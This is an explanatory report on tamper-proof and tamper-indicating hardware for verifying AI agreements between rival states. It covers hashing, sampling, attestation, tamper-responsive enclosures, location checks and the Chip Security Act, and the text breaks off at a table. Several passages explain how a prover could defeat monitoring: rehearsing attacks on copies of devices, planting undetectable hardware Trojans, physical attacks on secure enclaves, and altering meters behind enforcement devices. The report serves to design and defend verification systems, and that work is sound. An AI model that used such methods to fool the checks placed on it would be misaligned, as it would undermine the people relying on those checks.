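# Tamper-proof and tamper-indicating hardware for verifying AI commitments between rivals

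## What is an AI verification device, and why would rivals need one?

An AI verification device is hardware that gives one party evidence about how another party uses its AI chips. Suppose two rival states agree that large data centres may run only AI models that have passed an agreed set of safety tests. Each state wants to know that the other is keeping the agreement, but neither will let the other read its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) or the data its customers send in. A verification device would sit inside one state's data centre and produce evidence that the other state could believe. So far such devices exist as designs, components and early pilots.

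The field borrows the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover owns the monitored hardware and claims to be complying, and the verifier checks that claim without trusting the prover. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that two states that sign an agreement may each have to be both prover and verifier. A company can also be a prover, and a third party can be the verifier, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for civilian nuclear material. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "large" for data centres with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips.

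Rivals need evidence of each other's restraint because a side that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player can rely on the other, so they forgo a deal both would prefer. They also give an example from late in the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

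Inspectors who could read everything would settle most doubts about an AI agreement, but they could remember a rival's code or weights after seeing them. Switching the chips off avoids that problem, but it is a much bigger sacrifice because it also stops permitted work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the dependable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. A verification device is attractive because it could let permitted work continue.

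In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, US officials said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how the November understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), so it is unclear how either could check the other's compliance.

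### One claim, four stages

Under the imagined agreement, one rival might claim that a data centre ran only approved models between noon and one o'clock on a given day. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), an essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds parts for verification systems, gives a very similar claim as an example of what the technology should be able to prove.

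The first step is to **capture** evidence while the work is going on. A device might copy the data entering and leaving the building, log the chips' power use, or collect records that the chips produce. The choice limits what the verifier can learn. A power meter can show that the chips were busy at noon, but it reveals little about which model they were running.

The device then **commits** the prover to that evidence. It computes a short fingerprint of the records, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The prover keeps the records but can no longer swap them for more innocent ones without the swap being detectable, and the verifier learns nothing about the customers or the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside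 world. The prover must store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires.

In the **evaluate** step, days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover brings the matching records to a sealed computing facility that both sides oversee. The facility hashes each record again and compares the result with the earlier commitment. It can then rerun the declared model on the recorded prompts to see whether it gives the same answers, and check that the model is on the approved list. Reruns on AI chips do not always reproduce an output exactly, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a cheater may try to exploit.

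The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier draws *k* records, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier draws 3,200. The chance that every draw misses is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the prover about 96% of the time. The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a busier data centre needs no more draws. If the prover falsifies half as many records, the verifier needs about twice as many draws for the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that the facility recognises every false record it gets, which is harder than drawing the sample.

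Finally, the facility **discloses** a result, ideally just "pass" or "fail". Both sides need the answer to be this short, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*. The prover is protecting its weights and data, and the verifier may have to protect its tests. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass them. If a prover might refuse to hand over the records, an agreement can define that refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice is already to assume the worst of a state that will not cooperate.

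### Inside the data centre

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A server is a computer that contains several accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Operators stack servers in racks and wire the racks together into a pod, which can contain thousands of accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues design for sites with about 100,000 or more accelerators.

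Two networks run through such a site. The *backend* (or "east-west") network connects accelerators to one another. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the accelerators divide the work and constantly exchange tensors, the arrays of numbers that a model computes with. The *frontend* (or "north-south") network connects the servers to the outside. A customer's prompt comes in through a router at the edge of the site, passes through a gateway that removes its transit encryption, and travels through internal switches to a rack and a server. The answer returns by the same path.

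A device's position determines what evidence it can capture. A network tap (a device that copies traffic) on the frontend captures prompts and answers. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would not directly stop a secret training run behind it; they aim to stop the results from leaving unrecorded. A device on the backend could capture tensors, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports no published design that commits to tensors as they pass between machines. Other designs attach sensors to a server's power supply or put the monitoring inside the accelerator.

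### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes the result to a string that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash of a model's weights can identify the model on an approved list without revealing the weights. If a record is short or predictable, however, a verifier can guess its contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A careful design therefore mixes a secret random number into each record before hashing it.

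A digital signature shows which key signed a message and whether anyone has changed the message since. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a power meter signs the reading "14:00, 31 kilowatts" and the prover changes 31 to 13, the check fails. The check can't detect that somebody has clamped the meter to the wrong cable, because the meter's signature on the misleading reading will still be valid.

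The choice of signature scheme has recently become more pressing. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted to withstand quantum computers, because those standards rest on different mathematics. A device that must stay in place for years should probably use one of them to sign.

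Attestation combines hashes and signatures. When a chip starts up, it hashes the software it is loading. The verifier sends it a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing its identity, the software hash and that number. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the prover from replaying an old message from when the chip was running the right software. Attestation depends on the chip's private key staying secret, and security researchers have a long record of defeating the protections for such keys in commercial chips.

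### Four words about tampering

A verification device might be a steel box bolted to a server rack, containing a power meter and the private key that signs the meter's readings. The prover owns the building where the device sits, and can try to tamper with it in private for as long as it likes.

A box with thick walls and a lock that is hard to pick is *tamper-resistant*, because getting in takes time, skill and tools. Adding a seal across the lid, with a random pattern that the verifier photographed on the day of installation, makes the box *tamper-indicating*, or tamper-evident. An intruder can still get in, but an inspector can detect the break-in by comparing the seal with the photograph. The box is *tamper-responsive* if its walls are lined with a fine wire mesh and cutting a wire causes a circuit to erase the key. The box can then no longer sign readings, and the verifier notices that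 the signed readings have stopped. A *tamper-proof* box would be one that nobody could alter by any means, an ideal that no real box meets.

The verifier's role depends on which property the device has. Tamper resistance alone only delays an attack, and the owner of the building has plenty of time. A seal is useful only if somebody inspects it, so Baker and colleagues call for random inspections wherever the hardware is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. A tamper-responsive device acts without an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed processor, placed alongside the AI chip, that would wipe its secrets during a physical intrusion and could permanently blow fuses to do so.

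Authors use terms such as "tamper-proof" and "tamper-evident" inconsistently. Koopmanschap and Barten list "tamper-proof cameras" among the measures in existing proposals, while Baker and colleagues refer to tamper-evident cameras.

### The device among other checks

Hardware is only part of what a verifier could use. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people.

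| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Records that the AI chips produce and sign | Chip security may fail, and the verifier may not trust the supplier |
| Off-chip network taps | Data that pass between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Power draw and other physical readings | Analysis methods are unfinished and probably need a separate trusted cluster |
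| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who answer the verifier's questions | Accomplices may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Third parties have trouble checking the findings |

Verification devices belong to the first three rows. Baker and colleagues intend the full version of each layer to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The people-based layers could start soonest. Baker and colleagues think cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

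Estimates of how long that would take differ widely. Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), experts' expectations for hardware that would work between states ranged from production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

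Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts: confirming that declared work happened as declared, confirming that it obeyed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A device in a known data centre can help with the first three, but even one that worked perfectly would leave the fourth to other methods. A prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever part is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there.

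As the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

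## What must the device guarantee to each side?

A verification device has to satisfy two parties who each expect the other to abuse it. The verifier worries that the prover will feed it false evidence or hide some work from it. The prover worries that the verifier will use it to steal secrets, or to switch off the data centre in a crisis. Both also have practical demands, because they may never deploy a device that is expensive or slow.

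| Who needs it | Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Complete evidence | The records cover all the work that the agreement regulates, and gaps are visible |
| Verifier | Unforgeable evidence | The prover cannot change, invent or delete a record without detection |
| Prover | No leaks | Weights, code and customer data stay secret, and the device gives thieves no new way in |
| Prover | No hidden off-switch | Nobody can slow or stop the chips except under rules that the prover knows |
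| Both | Low cost and little delay | Permitted work continues at nearly its normal price and speed |
| Both | Retrofitting | The device works with chips that are already in use |
| Both | Rules that can change | A new test or limit does not require new hardware |
| Both | No single supplier to trust | One dishonest manufacturer cannot defeat the whole system |

Completeness is hard to prove. A prover can produce one record to show that an approved model ran at noon, but to show that nothing else ran, it must account for every chip at every hour. Harack and colleagues list this heavier burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verification.

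How much detail the verifier needs depends on the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a ban on training runs above an agreed size. It suggests that a cap on the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips could help verify the ban without anyone reading the prover's code. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers more demanding rules, such as lists of approved models and forbidden uses. Totals of computing power are little help in checking those rules, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each forward pass (a single run of a model over its input).

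The prover's fears have a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. The chip had a backdoor that let government agencies listen to voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide adoption. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that monitors for AI chips could fail in the same way if they lack strong protection against abuse by governments.

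### The worst case on both sides

The required strength of the guarantees depends on who might attack them. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, with the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world. The prover wants to break the agreement without being detected, and the verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data.

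A bank's auditor can usually rely on the company that made the bank's computers, but here a chip maker might collude with the prover or the verifier. A chip maker in the prover's country might hand over the private keys that its chips sign with, and one in the verifier's country might add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during design or manufacture. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) evaluated the known countermeasures and found that no single one gives sufficient protection. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any digital chip that its own country did not make, even after inspecting it.

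The prover can also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, test attacks in private, and use only the ones that work reliably. Disabling the device would expose the prover, so an attack would have to keep the device producing plausible records that survive later checks.

A hostile verifier has to get stolen data out of the building. Cankaya sees three routes: the link that carries the hashes, a side channel (an unintended physical path such as radio emission), and the inspectors or guards. To close the last route, the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

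Some agreements will face milder opponents. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* one, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an *openly adversarial* one, they do not care who finds out. A pact between companies under one government might be minimally adversarial. For rival states, the covertly adversarial setting is probably the right one to plan for while the agreement lasts.

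### Three specifications

Researchers have turned these demands into specifications that differ in important ways. Davidad's talk *flexHEG* sets out criteria for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed secure processor that would control what an AI chip can run. The criteria build on three standard properties in information security. *Confidentiality* means nobody else can read the owner's data, *integrity* means nobody can tamper with it, and *availability* means nobody can erase it or stop the owner's computations. Under Davidad's scheme, the owner keeps confidentiality and integrity whatever later updates the device receives. The governing authority gets power over availability alone, and may use it only under disclosed rules.

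O'Gara and colleagues drew their requirements from an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. These requirements cover both devices that report and devices that enforce, while Cankaya specifies a system that only reports.

| | Davidad | O'Gara and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Blocks forbidden computations | Reports, enforces or both | Reports |
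| Existing chips | Could sit beside a current chip or inside a future one | Retrofits are especially valuable | Retrofitting is required |
| Changes to the rules | Possible about every 10 minutes | Must adapt to new chips and AI methods | New screening software, same hardware |
| Cost | Minimal running cost at any scale | Economically viable | Below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
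| Physical protection | A sensing enclosure that disables the processor | Several layers of anti-tamper measures | Cameras, sensors or guards, with seals as an extra |

For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, Cankaya's ceiling would be $1 billion and the ideal less than $100 million. The percentages are a judgement about what politicians and companies will accept, and Cankaya adds that far higher costs would be sensible if they averted a catastrophe. Cankaya and colleagues also want their gateway to handle millions of data packets per second, the minimum for a single 100-gigabit link, with as little delay as possible. O'Gara and colleagues note that enclosures can keep engineers from repairing chips and that false alerts add up across a cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alert every ten years, 10,000 of them would give nearly three a day.

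Retrofitting matters because redesigning an accelerator could take several years, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and meanwhile manufacturers keep producing chips that lack the new features. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months, which rules out technology that nobody has validated yet.

The deepest disagreement is about physical protection. Davidad argues that a closed surface surrounds any device, so it should be possible to list every way through that surface and block each one with sensors and masking noise. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon achieve full protection against a highly capable attacker whose methods are unknown, and so requires people or cameras to watch the hardware. Davidad's argument shows that no law of physics forbids such an enclosure, but engineers might still miss a way through, and an attacker needs only one.

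### An opponent who wants to stay hidden

No device on either list would be perfect, but an idea from cryptography supports building one anyway. Cryptographers traditionally designed joint computations for two kinds of opponent: a *semi-honest* one, who follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, and a *malicious* one, who will do anything. Protection against the second kind is usually very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, defined an opponent in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought many parties in business, politics and diplomacy behave this way.

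Under their definition, honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, called the *deterrence factor*, but cheating may still succeed. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several encrypted versions of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. Someone who corrupts one version out of ten escapes this check only if that version stays closed, which has a one in ten chance of happening. With ten versions and a similar setting elsewhere in the protocol, the deterrence factor is about 90%, and the protocol takes much less computation than full protection would.

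Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements. Cheating does not pay if

*q* × *L* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss that follows detection and *G* is the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to a state, and exposure would cost it 40. The state should hold back if it thinks the chance of detection is above 25%. Repetition also works against the cheater. If each attempt carries an independent 10% risk, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of exposure.

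A cheater may keep what it gained even after being caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money, and their strictest definition requires that a caught cheater learn nothing. A verifier of AI commitments may be unable to ensure this, because if it discovers a secret training run after the run has finished, the prover already has the model. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must then be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. If detection also destroyed the gain, a penalty larger than the gain would be enough.

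The argument may not hold for a government that expects a decisive military advantage, because it may accept any penalty its rivals can impose. A government can also leave the agreement and stop hiding. The argument also assumes that an alarm means cheating, but Cankaya acknowledges that a failed hash check could come from a cosmic ray or a software fault, so a prover with a believable excuse faces a lower effective *q*.

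### How many devices to inspect

Inspections are one way to raise *q*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a procedure in which inspectors pick a random sample of chips by identification number, get access to them from the operator, and check each one for tampering. Visits should often come at short notice and at random times. The same procedure would work for verification devices.

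The formula for sampling records also applies to devices. If the prover has altered a fraction *p* of the devices and the inspectors make *n* random draws, the chance of drawing at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that is about 95%. At a site with 100,000 devices, 100 of them altered, the inspectors would examine 3% of the total.

Inspectors may not recognise every altered device that they draw. If they recognise only a fraction *s*, each draw exposes the prover with probability *p* × *s*, and the formula becomes

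1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

With *s* = 50%, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.9995^3,000, or about 78%. The inspectors could get back to 95% by examining 6,000 devices.

This remedy works only if inspectors miss tampering at random, as when a tired inspector overlooks a scratched seal half the time. A 50% detection rate could also mean that inspectors always notice one method of tampering and never notice another. A prover who had rehearsed on copies of the device would know which method to use. The value of *s* for that method would be zero, and so would the chance of detection, even if inspectors opened all 100,000 devices.

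Some hardware flaws may escape inspection. Cankaya points to researchers who made a hardware Trojan by changing how impurities are distributed in the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. It would be very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. If a factory put such a flaw into every device, sampling would still fail. A larger sample would not help, but better inspection methods or a design that does not depend on the suspect chip would.

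Sampling also detects large violations more reliably than small ones. If the prover needs to alter 1,000 of the 100,000 devices, about 300 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it needs to alter only one, even 3,000 inspections give just a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because random sampling and approximate measurements may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. It would help if negotiators chose rules that can't be broken with only a few devices.

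### Detecting a violation and preventing one

A device used for verification only has to reveal cheating. If the prover breaks a seal in March and an inspector finds it in April, the verifier has learned what it needed to know. This is why Baker and colleagues can settle for tamper-evident hardware and random inspections, even for secure boot, the feature that lets a chip start only with approved software.

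Governments decide how to respond to an apparent violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls and reciprocal non-compliance among the possible responses. The time available to respond depends on the violation. Monthly inspections could expose a three-month training run before it finished, but somebody could misuse an existing model within hours.

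Automatic enforcement means the hardware itself blocks forbidden work. O'Gara and colleagues describe one version, *offline licensing*, in which a chip measures its own use and slows down or stops when its licence runs out. Each licence carries the issuer's digital signature, a number that rises with every new licence, and the identity of one chip, so the owner cannot forge a licence, use it twice or copy it to another chip. But an owner who can alter the meter, or the circuit that slows the chip, can do forbidden work without a licence, and finding a broken seal a month later cannot undo that work.

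An enforcement device must therefore withstand an attack or react during it. Davidad wants a processor under physical attack to "fail bricked", meaning that it becomes useless and leaves no accessible data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into a chip, each of which would separately check for a current authorisation. An off-switch in firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) is quicker to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it by compromising a single point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that hardware-based remote enforcement is "highly speculative" and "unproven".

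The device must also be stronger when the attacker has more skill and money. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. By that definition, an enclosure that is tamper-proof against a company could be only tamper-resistant against a state.

Enforcement is riskier for the prover as well. A false alarm from a reporting device starts an argument, but one from an enforcement device can stop a data centre. Anyone who gained control of the enforcement device could also stop the data centre on purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect the prover from a hostile verifier, but it could let an ally of the prover block a justified shutdown.

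### Requirements that conflict

Some of the requirements conflict, such as **openness and secrecy**. A prover who can read the full design of a device can look for backdoors, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest open-source designs partly for this reason. But chip companies may fear that publication would expose their intellectual property and help attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only how the chip's monitoring mechanism works. This may not be enough between rival states, because the prover could suspect a backdoor in the unpublished part. Secrecy may also protect the verifier less than it hopes, because a state that owns thousands of devices can take some of them apart.

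The rules can raise the same difficulty. Davidad wants them to be partly public but would allow confidential material for evaluations. The owner would then have to accept some tests without seeing them.

**Flexibility** enlarges the device's *attack surface*, the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. If the device accepts new rules every ten minutes, a forged instruction could weaken the monitoring or shut down the chips. Davidad would require a quorum of parties to authorise changes and would let them permanently rule out certain future restrictions. Davidad also argues that software can be free of exploitable bugs, citing a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. Extending that work to Nvidia's chip drivers would take a great deal of labour and would not stop physical attacks.

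Cankaya handles the problem by dividing the work between the devices that capture evidence and the sealed facility that evaluates the records. The devices would have simple, fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, and the changeable software would run in the facility. This moves most of the complexity into the facility, which makes it the more attractive target. But the facility handles only a small sample of the records and has no customers waiting for answers, so its designers can give up speed for security.

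**Inspection** conflicts with confidentiality, which Harack and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff". An inspector who opens a server to examine a device may see how the prover has built its cluster, or may leave something behind. Cankaya's draft proposes automating checks wherever possible and letting the verifier's radio and sound sensors send out only an alarm, but it also relies on guards, cameras and random inspections. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so a prover who wants fewer visits has a reason to help develop better devices.

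The conflict is mildest for parts that hold no secrets, such as an optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre and stores no data. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap while the system is running, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice and cut it open.

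## Can the security features in today's AI chips do the job?

Today's data-centre accelerators can reject altered software at start-up, identify themselves with a secret key, and sign reports about their own state. These security features resemble parts of a verification device. Chip makers offer them mainly to cloud customers, who run their programs on machines they don't own. A rival state could ask for the same reports without waiting for new hardware. Whether it should believe them depends on who made the chip and what the chip's owner can do to it in private.

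### What a signed report proves

*Secure boot* controls the software that a chip loads when it powers on. The chip's first instructions are built into the silicon, where nobody can rewrite them. They check the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware and halt if the signature is wrong. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. If the owner installs altered firmware, the chip does not start. But secure boot checks only the manufacturer's software, so a chip with genuine firmware can still train a forbidden model.

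The chip also needs an identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes Nvidia's version as an identity fused into the hardware, plus signed hashes of the firmware and configuration. The manufacturer signs a certificate for each chip's public key, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can tell a real Nvidia chip from an imitation. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), processors, accelerators and network chips can already prove in this way that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

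With *confidential computing*, the report also covers the customer's own program. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The TEE can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

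To show that a server ran an approved model at noon, a prover could load a program that hashes the model's weights before using them, and have the TEE sign that hash together with the program's own hash. The verifier compares both hashes with an approved list, but it has to study the program beforehand, because if the program can swap in another model after the TEE signs, its hash proves very little about what the server did next.

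A report also covers only one machine at one moment. The prover could restart the server with different software five minutes later, so the verifier needs frequent reports or a reliable record of every restart. The reports might not reveal a server that never sends one, so the verifier still needs an inventory or an inspection to learn how many chips there are.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

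A chip maker that colludes with the prover could hand over its keys or sign a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Other companies manufacture the chip, supply parts of its circuit design and write some of its firmware, and any of them could weaken it by accident or on orders from their governments. An accelerator also works alongside the server's main processor, which often comes from a different company and has its own TEE and keys, so the verifier often has to worry about two sets of suppliers.

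If a Chinese data centre uses Nvidia chips, an American verifier might accept the signatures, but the Chinese prover has to worry about what else the chips can do. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator cited American experts for the claim that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and a remote shutdown, according to a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia answered that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Attestation cannot settle that dispute, because Nvidia supplies the keys that sign the reports.

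If the data centre uses Huawei chips, China has less reason to fear the hardware, but the United States would have to rely on keys from a company that Beijing may be able to command. Attestation works well when both sides trust the manufacturer, but two rivals may not have such a manufacturer unless they can inspect a chip well enough for both to rely on it.

The prover is a threat even if the manufacturer is honest. Three attacks published in autumn 2025, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the guarantees of its TEE. After such an attack, a signed report is no longer good evidence of what the machine is running, and the secrets inside the TEE are not safe.

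*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) concludes from an August 2025 Nvidia white paper that the company did not design its Confidential Compute system to resist advanced physical attacks. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to handle. A cloud customer may be able to accept this weakness, because a cloud company that attacked its own servers would risk its business. A state hiding a training run has a much stronger motive to attack its own machines.

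### Finding a chip by the speed of light

The most advanced governance use of AI chips' security features is *location verification*, which checks where a chip is. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale.

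In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most about 100 km. The greatest possible distance is

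*r* = ½ × *v* × *t*,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of light in fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km and cannot be in China. Several servers give several circles, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where they all overlap.

The chip's owner can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is close, while a slow one could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. So the servers have to be near the places where the chips are supposed to be, and the rules have to cover what happens when a chip does not answer in time.

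Accuracy depends heavily on the number and position of the servers. When Alpay and Alpay used timings to 30 reference points, the smallest circle around a rented chip had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings fitted both the declared site in Sofia and Reykjavik. A denser set of 169 public measurement probes placed a B200, a recent Nvidia accelerator, within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The analysis excludes one probe that reported a physically impossible time, apparently because its registered position was wrong. An older V100 chip had fewer probes nearby and could be located only to within 270 km.

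*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024, judged timing to be much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. GPS signals also do not get through the walls of data centres, as Transformer notes. IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars, and that 100 to 500 new servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, which suggests that a regulator might not need to build its own.

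In 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, one of the report's researchers told Tavenner. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the methods' costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in the simulations, but CSET recommends them as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

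On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It did not say when the requirement would start. Customers already use the software, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The software combines operating data from the servers with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

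### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

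The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism must reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether anyone has diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". Commerce could choose ping-based checks or periodic on-site audits. Rehman points out that periodic audits need not be random, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

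In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) and takes some of its language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote on the bill within days, but as of 9 December the tracking requirements were not yet law.

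### Why export controls are an easier problem

Export controls let one state watch where its own products go, and an agreement between rivals would need much more.

| | US export controls | Agreement between rivals |
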